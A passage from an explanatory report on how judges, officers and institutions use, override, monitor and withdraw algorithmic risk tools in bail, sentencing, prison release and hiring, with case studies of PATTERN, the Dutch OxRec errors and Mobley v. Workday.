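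Imai and colleagues argue that whether the PSA improved these decisions depends on how bad it is to require bail needlessly. The worse it is, the stronger the case for showing judges the score, because seeing it made them require bail less often. Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores in general for predicting only what a defendant will do if released without bail. Someone who would offend with or without bail can get the same score as someone whom bail would stop. They propose a "triage score" that accounts for what a defendant would do in both cases, but they have not yet built one for any court.

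### Overrides in Virginia, Kentucky and the laboratory

The trials found no significant effect on racial disparity in Dane County, but studies of overrides elsewhere have been less reassuring. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the offender's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges departed from its advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black offenders received longer ones. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) cites the same study as evidence that overrides can disadvantage older defendants, so the leniency linked to age presumably went to younger people.

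A judge may have good reasons to depart from a risk tool's advice at sentencing. These tools usually treat youth as a sign of higher risk, whereas a judge may consider a young offender less to blame. A judge who departs from the advice has therefore not necessarily misjudged the risk. Longer sentences for defendants of a particular race are much harder to justify.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so the estimate doesn't account for anything else the judges knew. The tool's influence faded over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see this as a reason to worry less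 about automation bias, but it also means an early evaluation could overstate a tool's lasting effect.

Kentucky's bail decisions appear to follow the same pattern as Virginia's sentences. Riley cites Alex Albright's 2019 study of the Kentucky decisions, along with a later study of judicial discretion, as evidence that judges' overrides more often favour white defendants and go against Black and Latino ones. Such overrides could leave a racial gap even if the recommendations themselves were equal across groups.

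Ben Green and Yiling Chen's 2019 experiment suggests that a risk score can also affect how people judge defendants of different races before any decision is made. Participants predicted whether defendants would offend or miss court, and only some of them saw the score. Later accounts disagree about whether seeing it made participants more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say it did, but that participants were still less accurate than the score alone. They also report that participants who saw the score made fewer false positive predictions about both Black and white defendants, but that it affected the two groups unequally when the defendants were high-risk. The participants were not judges and nobody's freedom depended on their answers, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can occur than of how large it would be in court.

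### Which judges' overrides improve accuracy

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the US to introduce a pretrial risk tool. They wanted to separate two reasons for overriding it. A judge may want to release more or fewer people than the tool recommends, or may believe its risk estimate is wrong for a particular defendant.

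Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss a hearing or are arrested again. If the court had instead released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, 14 would have done so. The judge's overrides therefore led to two more such failures for the same number of releases. The judge jailed some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They did this by extrapolating from strict to lenient judges, much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

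On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. The remaining 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct. These judges became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a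 case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The better judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Angelova and colleagues studied only 62 judges. The best 10% were therefore about six people, too few to support a general rule about whom to appoint. The finding that most overrides made predictions worse is stronger, because it held when Angelova's team changed the definition of misconduct and the method of extrapolation.

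This finding may be consistent with the Dane County result, in which the judges made fewer errors than the tool, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with a tool that recommended cash bail much more often. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still make more mistakes if its threshold is too low. The courts and tools also differed.

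### New York City's judges and the release recommendation

New York City's Release Assessment estimates how likely a defendant is to attend every hearing. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognisance (without bail or supervision) for 88% of defendants. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

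The racial gap in violent felony cases arose almost entirely after the tool had made its recommendation:

| Violent felony cases | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 78% | 77% |
| Judge followed that recommendation | 26% | 43% |
| Both, as a share of all defendants | 20% | 33% |
| Judge set bail or detained despite it | 44% | 29% |

If judges had followed the recommendation equally often for both groups, the 13-percentage-point gap in the third row would have nearly disappeared. An audit of the tool alone would have found almost no disparity in these recommendations.

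The gap in how often judges followed a release recommendation shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 after Goh and colleagues adjusted for borough, year, charge, criminal history, housing and other characteristics. The other 8 points can still be harmful, because the tool already takes account of past convictions, missed hearings and housing. Suppose an old warrant lowers a defendant's score by three points, but the score is still high enough for a release recommendation. A judge who then requires bail because of the warrant has counted it twice. If one group has more old warrants than another, counting them twice will widen the gap even if the judge treats everyone with a warrant alike.

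Judges also reacted strongly to the charge. They followed 48% of release recommendations for violent felony assault but only 11% for firearms and other weapons charges. Yet people charged with violent felonies in New York are more likely than others to return to court. Judges released only 39% of people charged with violent felonies on recognisance, even when they had the highest possible score. An earlier study of bail decisions, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges tended to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the current charge was serious, and to release high-risk people when it was minor.

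Goh and colleagues conclude that judges should follow the tool more often. Their case is fairly strong, because 90% of defendants attended every hearing when the tool recommended release and the judge released them. But judges chose whom to release, and the defendants they held might have attended less often if released. New York law also tells judges to consider some factors that the tool leaves out, including whether the charge involves serious harm, although the law directs judges to choose the conditions needed to secure the defendant's return. Goh and colleagues also could not tell whether the judges had read the recommendation.

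In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed 72% of release recommendations in the Bronx but only 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Prosecutors' requests, which judges also hear, could explain part of this difference.

### Officers can change the score before a judge sees it

The New York comparison assumes that the tool alone determines the recommendation, but the officer who fills in the form can also influence it. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and watched officers at work in eight places. Virginia's tool includes questions about employment and history of drug abuse that have no single obvious answer. Two officers in the same agency gave different rules for counting a defendant as employed. One required 20 hours of work a week, whether or not the defendant paid tax on the income, while the other required 30 hours and did not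 count odd jobs.

Suppose lack of employment adds one point, and that point changes a defendant's recommendation from release to detention. The first officer would count people who do 25 hours of casual work a week as employed, and the second would not. Where casual work is more common in one racial group, the second officer's rule will widen the gap in recommendations, and the decomposition at the start of this section would attribute that gap to the tool.

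Some officers adjust answers deliberately. One told Riley about defendants who were near a cutoff: "I will go back and play with it." The officer wanted to see whether a different answer changed the recommendation, and sometimes kept the more favourable one. A judge who received that score could not know that the officer had tried two versions.

Officers suspected that some jail staff found interviews a nuisance to arrange and so reported that defendants had declined them. Without an interview, a defendant has no risk score, and a judge may take that as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate.

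Virginia also lets officers formally override the tool's recommendation, but they must explain why in writing and should not do so in more than 15% of cases. Officers can avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding a note about aggravating circumstances. Some recommended jail for people addicted to drugs because they feared those people would die if released. Others recommended against release in rape or child sexual abuse cases because they feared blame if the defendant offended again. One officer preferred to override the tool and let the judge reverse that decision.

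This discretion would remain even without the interview. The PSA doesn't require an interview, but someone still has to decide which past convictions count as violent, and Riley found counties in one state that interpreted the same factors differently. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, which makes training and supervision easier. Its officers still write reports on defendants' finances and past conduct that can persuade a judge to depart from the score. Riley's interviews show how discretion enters the process, but not how often it changes a recommendation or which groups it harms most.

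### Did a risk tool reduce disparity in federal courts?

In the federal system, pretrial officers recommend release or detention, and judges agree with them about 87% of the time. *Understanding racial disparities in pretrial detention recommendations to shape policy reform* (Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp, 2023) found that officers were 34% more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was widest in ambiguous cases that left officers the most discretion, including those of defendants with little or no criminal record.

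*Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* (Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya, 2024), a later study by the same researchers, found that this disparity has shrunk. It analysed 653,643 cases from October 2004 to March 2024. Black defendants went from being 68% more likely than white defendants to be recommended for detention to 17% more likely. The researchers report this as a 75% reduction, though the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate fell by about 30%, from 1.68 to 1.17.

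Officers began using a tool called the Pretrial Risk Assessment in 2009. By October 2011, they were completing it before the hearing in more than half of cases. Lowenkamp and colleagues tested whether the trend changed at that point. In their model, the ratio started at 1.56 and rose slightly to 1.64. It then dropped by 0.08 in October 2011 and kept falling, to 1.18 in 2024. The 75% figure comes from fitting a single straight line to the whole period. The model that allows for changes in the trend gives a smaller reduction in the excess, about 69%.

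The sudden drop's timing links it most directly to the tool, but it makes up only about a sixth of the fall after October 2011. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.157, so the true drop could have been close to zero. The tool could also have caused the slower decline if officers gradually learned to rely on it, but changes in policing, prosecution or the mix of cases could have produced the same pattern. Every federal district adopted the tool, and the researchers could not find suitable districts with low use to compare with those that used it heavily. They therefore say their results do not show that the tool caused the decline.

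A falling ratio can also result from harsher treatment of everyone. If officers recommend detention for 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white ones, the ratio is 1.67. If those shares rise to 80% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.33, though the gap is still 20 percentage points and more people of both races face detention. Federal detention rates rose over these years. Lowenkamp and colleagues' headline ratio is not adjusted for that rise. They got similar results after adjusting for the detention rate and several types of charge, so the rise does not explain the whole decline.

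The study is good evidence against the prediction that a risk tool must make racial disparity worse, since disparity fell while officers were using one, but it is weak evidence that the tool caused the fall. Lowenkamp also helped develop the tool and works for the office that administers the federal courts, which is another reason to want an independent study with a comparison group.

### When overrides help, and what a court should record

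Overrides are most likely to reduce disparity when the recommendations are too harsh, mainly for one group, as the interim results suggest happened in Dane County. They can also help when a judge knows something relevant that the form omits, such as a defendant's place in a treatment programme. They tend to widen disparity when judges count a criminal record twice, react to the charge rather than the risk, or have wide discretion in ambiguous cases.

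A smaller gap is not always an improvement, though. In the example at the start of this section, judges could close the gap by detaining another 190 people from the second group. A court should therefore look at the number of needless detentions in each group as well as the difference between them. To do that, and to find out who caused a gap, it needs more than the final decision:

| What the court wants to know | What it should record |
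|---|---|
| Whether officers changed the score | Each answer, where it came from and any later edits, with a second officer rescoring a random sample of cases |
| Whether the recommendation influenced the judge | Whether the judge opened the report, and what the officer and prosecutor recommended |
| Whether overrides favour one group | The tool's recommendation, the judge's decision and the defendant's race, including cases where the judge agreed with the tool |
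| Whether the decision led to detention | The bail amount, whether the defendant paid it and the number of days in jail |
| Whether overrides were accurate | Missed hearings and new arrests, the judge's identity and how the court assigned the case |

Judges should give a reason for each override. A judge may not give the real reason, but the court can check whether judges treat other defendants the same way when the stated reason applies to them. If judges cite an unstable address when they detain Black defendants, but usually release white defendants with the same score and equally unstable addresses, the address does not explain the difference in treatment.

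Even with good records, it takes time to tell whether an individual judge is biased. Suppose the tool recommends release for 250 defendants from each of two groups, and a judge detains 27% of one group and 20% of the other. The z-statistic is 1.8, so chance could explain the gap. Combining several judges' cases would help, but it could hide one biased judge, just as pooled hiring data can hide one biased employer.

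Records of ordinary cases also cannot show what judges would have done without the score. To find out, a court could withhold the score in a random half of cases, as Dane County did, and compare decisions and outcomes between the two halves for each racial group. This comparison isn't possible if the tool is introduced to everyone at once, as it was in the federal courts.

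## Monitoring a tool in use and deciding when to withdraw it

A tool that passes every check before launch can become unfair later if the vendor updates the model, the employer moves the cut-off or different people apply. It may also contain an error that nobody notices until someone compares its predictions with what happened.

### What to track and how often

An employer using a CV ranker or a court using a risk score could follow a schedule like this, though no law requires this exact one.

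| What to track | How often | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for a fixed set of test cases, including altered-case pairs | Weekly, and before any change to the model, its instructions or the cut-off | Pause if scores move and nobody can explain why |
| Outcomes by group, at each stage and for each job or charge | Monthly counts, tested once enough people have passed through | Investigate an impact ratio below 0.8; pause if chance and the needs of the job cannot explain it |
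| Overrides by group and direction | Monthly | Investigate if reviewers overrule the tool mostly for one group, or almost never |
| Complaints and requests for reconsideration | As they arrive | Pause if one reveals a fault that affects other people |
| The mix of applicants or defendants | Quarterly | Repeat the audit if the mix has changed a good deal |
| Calibration and error rates by group (mainly for courts) | Yearly | Correct or withdraw the tool if a score means different things for different groups |

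Fixed test cases give the fastest warning. An employer that runs the same 200 invented CVs every Monday will notice within a week if an update has made the tool mark down career gaps, provided it already knows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. The employer still needs counts from real applicants, because the test cases can't detect a change in who applies.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a tool is fair, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them and never see how it scored anyone else.

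### How long a real change takes to detect

Suppose a tool advances 30% of men and 30% of women until an update lowers the women's rate to 24%. The impact ratio is now 0.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, the employer needs about this many people in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

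If a tool advances 30% of men and the rate for women falls from 30% to 24%, an employer needs data on about 855 men and 855 women to detect the gap reliably. With 50 applicants of each sex a month, collecting that data would take 17 months, and by then about 51 fewer women would have advanced than at the old rate. A test after only 200 of each would detect the gap about 27% of the time. If the women's rate fell to 15%, about 118 people per group would be enough.

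More frequent testing produces more false alarms. An employer that runs a separate test on each month's applicants has a 46% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap in a year, even if the tool treats both groups alike. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for investigating the tool than for pausing it. Reading 30 rejected CVs and checking whether the vendor has changed anything takes a day or so, and may settle the matter long before 855 people have applied.

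### PATTERN, a tool with regular revalidation

Revalidation means repeating the accuracy and bias tests on newer data. The US government has published an unusually full record of revalidating PATTERN, which the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate whether people will reoffend after release. PATTERN adds up points for up to 15 items, such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed courses. It has separate versions for men and women, and for any rearrest and violent rearrest. Each version sorts people into minimum, low, medium or high risk.

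The rating affects how soon people can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales can earn another five days. Over twelve 30-day periods, a prisoner rated low can therefore earn up to 180 days, and one rated medium up to 120. The 2018 First Step Act, which required the tool, also requires the Attorney General to review it every year and look for unwarranted disparities.

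The first review of PATTERN found basic mistakes. The tool came into use in January 2020, and that autumn two outside consultants checked its data and code. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, published their findings in *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The published points table gave women up to 20 points for criminal history on the violence scale instead of the correct maximum of 10, and 20 points were enough for a medium rating. The developers had also counted each day in the prison industries programme as a separate completed course, and recorded people as finishing other courses when they had only taken part.

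When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of the 60 possible weights changed. About 11% of men and 10% of women moved to a different risk level, and 5,478 people crossed the line between low and medium. According to the first version of the report, all 14,170 people whose level had changed would be reassessed. A revised version cut the number to 1,745, because the Bureau would fix only the errors in the points table while the refitted model awaited approval.

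The review also repeated an earlier claim that PATTERN appeared well calibrated by race. The evidence was an AUC between 0.75 and 0.80 for every racial group, but AUC measures ranking, not calibration. The consultants later properly tested calibration on the original data and found that PATTERN overstated some groups' risk. Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely to be rearrested than white people with the same score.

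The Bureau adopted the refitted model, version 1.3, in April 2022. The Attorney General changed the cut-offs for the general scales at the same time. The new cut-offs reduced the racial gap in risk levels, but the same score still meant different things for different racial groups.

The fourth report, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. Overall accuracy was steady, with AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776. The table shows the general scales for the larger groups. "Rearrest" includes a return to federal custody within three years. The last column compares each group with white people of the same sex and score.

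| | Rearrested | Rated medium or high | False positive rate | Rearrested, among those rated medium or high | Rearrest at the same score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% | 38% | 19% | 72% | – |
| Black men | 50% | 59% | 41% | 66% | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men | 42% | 39% | 23% | 66% | −4.3 |
| Native American men | 72% | 65% | 41% | 83% | +12.5 |
| White women | 34% | 20% | 11% | 63% | – |
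| Black women | 27% | 21% | 13% | 54% | −7.9 |
| Hispanic women | 28% | 15% | 9% | 57% | −4.4 |
| Native American women | 55% | 25% | 11% | 80% | +11.1 |

PATTERN's false positive rate for Black men is twice its rate for white men, and its medium and high ratings are also less reliable for Black men. This is harder to defend than the COMPAS result, because COMPAS's flags were about as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones. Raising PATTERN's cut-off for Black men would narrow both gaps, so the usual conflict between the two measures does not justify them. However, a separate cut-off by race would face the constitutional obstacle that rules out most such corrections.

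Differences in rearrest rates cannot explain the result for Black women at all. PATTERN rated slightly more of them than white women medium or high, although fewer of them were rearrested. (The report's text gives much lower shares for both groups, but those figures match its table for the violence scale.)

The violence scale instead underpredicts arrests for Black men, who were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offence. Because the extra credits require a low rating on both scales, correcting both would make some Black men eligible for the credits and others ineligible.

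The National Institute of Justice calls the unequal prediction its leading concern and says the problem is getting worse for Black men and women. For Black women, the gap was 7.9 points, up from 6.9 among people released the year before. That rise could easily be chance, because an estimate based on 1,237 Black women and 2,112 white women is uncertain by roughly three points either way. But the gap has appeared in every revalidation since December 2021, so chance does not explain the gap itself.

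Annual reports have therefore measured the problem repeatedly without correcting it. One proposed remedy is to predict new convictions instead of arrests. This would exclude arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but it would not remove the effect of heavier policing. The Bureau announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, in September 2023 to collect the necessary data. A year later, nobody could say when the data would be ready.

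The reports also follow people for three years, so everyone in the 2024 report had left prison before PATTERN came into use. The next report was to be the first to include people who had been scored while in prison, some of whom may have left early because of their scores. As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons listed no revalidation of PATTERN later than August 2024, despite the annual requirement. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee time credits, but the announcement does not mention PATTERN.

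### A Dutch tool with its formulas swapped

The Dutch probation service used a faulty risk tool, OxRec, for years without revalidating it after launch. Probation officers used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. OxRec uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate whether a suspect or offender will reoffend within two years. Officers include the result in their advice to prosecutors and courts.

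The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) read the source code in 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, identifies three errors that had been in the software since 2018. The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa, so it understated prisoners' risk and overstated everyone else's. It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. It also classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners, but because the formulas were swapped, these people were still scored with the correct one.

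The design also had weaknesses. Oxford University researchers had fitted the weights to data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. In Sweden, "employed" meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. The Dutch version treated everyone as if they had no severe mental illness, which lowered the scores of people who did. When the tool was checked on Dutch data before launch, its AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The developers responded by lowering everyone's estimated risk without refitting the weights.

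The inspectorate estimates that correcting the errors it found would have changed the risk category in about 21% of cases for reoffending of any kind, usually to a higher one, and 6% for violent reoffending. It calculated these figures, which ministers have repeated to parliament, by running all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the correct and incorrect versions, rather than by using real cases. Each combination counted once, however many offenders it fitted, if any, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be well above or below 21%.

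Officers were supposed to compare each score with their own judgement, but they could not see the weights and had no way to notice the swap. Their final assessment matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. A training podcast had told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss, which was unlikely to encourage anyone who doubted a score. Two routine checks would probably have caught the error: working out a few scores by hand from the published formula, and comparing predicted and actual reoffending separately for prisoners and non-prisoners.

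The service also did not investigate a warning about discrimination. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and five years later it had still not measured the effect. The inspectorate concluded that using neighbourhood and income in this way was unlawful without certain safeguards, which the service had not put in place. The inspectorate did not test whether the tool had treated ethnic groups differently.

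### Can outsiders tell whether an employer is complying?

PATTERN and OxRec are public tools, and official reviewers could examine how they work. Outsiders checking a private employer usually start with its website. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers for the bias audits and applicant notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires from employers that use automated hiring tools. They found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices.

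The other employers did not necessarily break the law, even though these numbers look dismal. Some may not use such tools. Others may use one and say that the law does not cover it, because the city's rules apply only when a tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides human conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide for itself that it has nothing to publish. Employers can also notify applicants in a job advertisement or by email, so a search of their websites might miss the notice. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that appears to have published nothing is breaking the law.

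The city's enforcement has had the same difficulty. New York State's comptroller audited DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The audit did not decide whether any of the companies broke the law. The department struggled most with employers that had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Companies that publish nothing are therefore harder to catch than those that publish a flawed audit.

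DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, which may produce better evidence but does not strengthen enforcement. The department would do better to ask employers directly which tools they use and how recruiters treat the scores.

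### What *Mobley v. Workday* can reveal

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it would not otherwise publish. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, that all of them rejected him, and that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

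The early rulings in the lawsuit against Workday concerned who could be sued and who could join the case, not whether its tools discriminate. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their screening to its software. This matters to every vendor because discrimination law is mainly aimed at employers. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 or over can join if Workday's tools screened them out. In July 2025 she included applicants screened with HiredScore, which Workday had bought, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had used it.

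Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. This figure indicates how many people the case could affect, but not how many of the rejections involved an AI recommendation or how many of those recommendations were unlawful.

The customer list shows what litigation can add. New York's audits do not cover age, often pool employers' data and seldom reveal which features each employer switched on. A court can order disclosure of all this, along with internal test results and records of individual scores. It can also let the other side's experts analyse the material. But the collective action came 27 months after the complaint. Evidence can stay under seal, and a settlement would probably leave the public without a finding either way.

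### Stopping a tool

An organisation that may have to switch a tool off needs another way to do the work. The Dutch inspectorate warned the probation service's directors in July 2025. The service repaired the swapped formulas that autumn but did not stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026. The state secretary for justice told parliament that the service had needed the time to agree new working arrangements (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). If the service had written those arrangements in 2018, it might have stopped within days.

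Officers now assess risk with the structured questionnaire they already used, and the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) suggests that a colleague check the result. The service intends to bring OxRec back after verifying the software in full and investigating the two suspected proxies. Until then, it should also monitor the officers' assessments by group, because the people who replace a tool may be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

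An employer that withdraws a screening tool usually has recruiters read the CVs instead. At three minutes each, 1,000 CVs take 50 hours. If recruiters don't have that much time, they could read 400 chosen at random, which leaves some good applications unread but gives every applicant the same chance of being considered. Going back to the previous version of the model is quicker, but it is safe only if that version passed an audit and does not share the fault.

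The next decision is which past cases to reopen. The Dutch government says it cannot establish whether OxRec's errors changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards. That is true, but a partial remedy may still be possible. The inspectorate noted that the service could have refitted the tool using data collected since 2018, so many of the original answers probably still exist. The service could rescore those cases and have an officer review anyone whose category changes and who is still in prison or under supervision. The US Bureau of Prisons did something similar when it set out to reassess 1,745 prisoners. An employer could do the same for rejected applicants while a vacancy is still open, if it has kept their CVs and scores and recorded the model version and cut-off.

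Someone also needs clear authority to stop the tool. In the Netherlands, no single person or body was responsible for OxRec, and the directors of three organisations had to agree on what to do. In the US, the Bureau of Prisons cannot abandon risk scoring because the First Step Act requires it. The Attorney General must also approve changes to the model. For 15 months after the first review, until version 1.3 was ready, the Bureau therefore kept using weights it knew were based on faulty data.

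The person who runs the monitoring should be able to pause a tool the same day they find a problem, without the consent of the manager who bought it. Restarting it should be harder, requiring a more senior official's signature and a new audit of the corrected version. An employer that rents its software needs a contract that lets it stop using the tool without penalty and requires the vendor to announce every update in advance.
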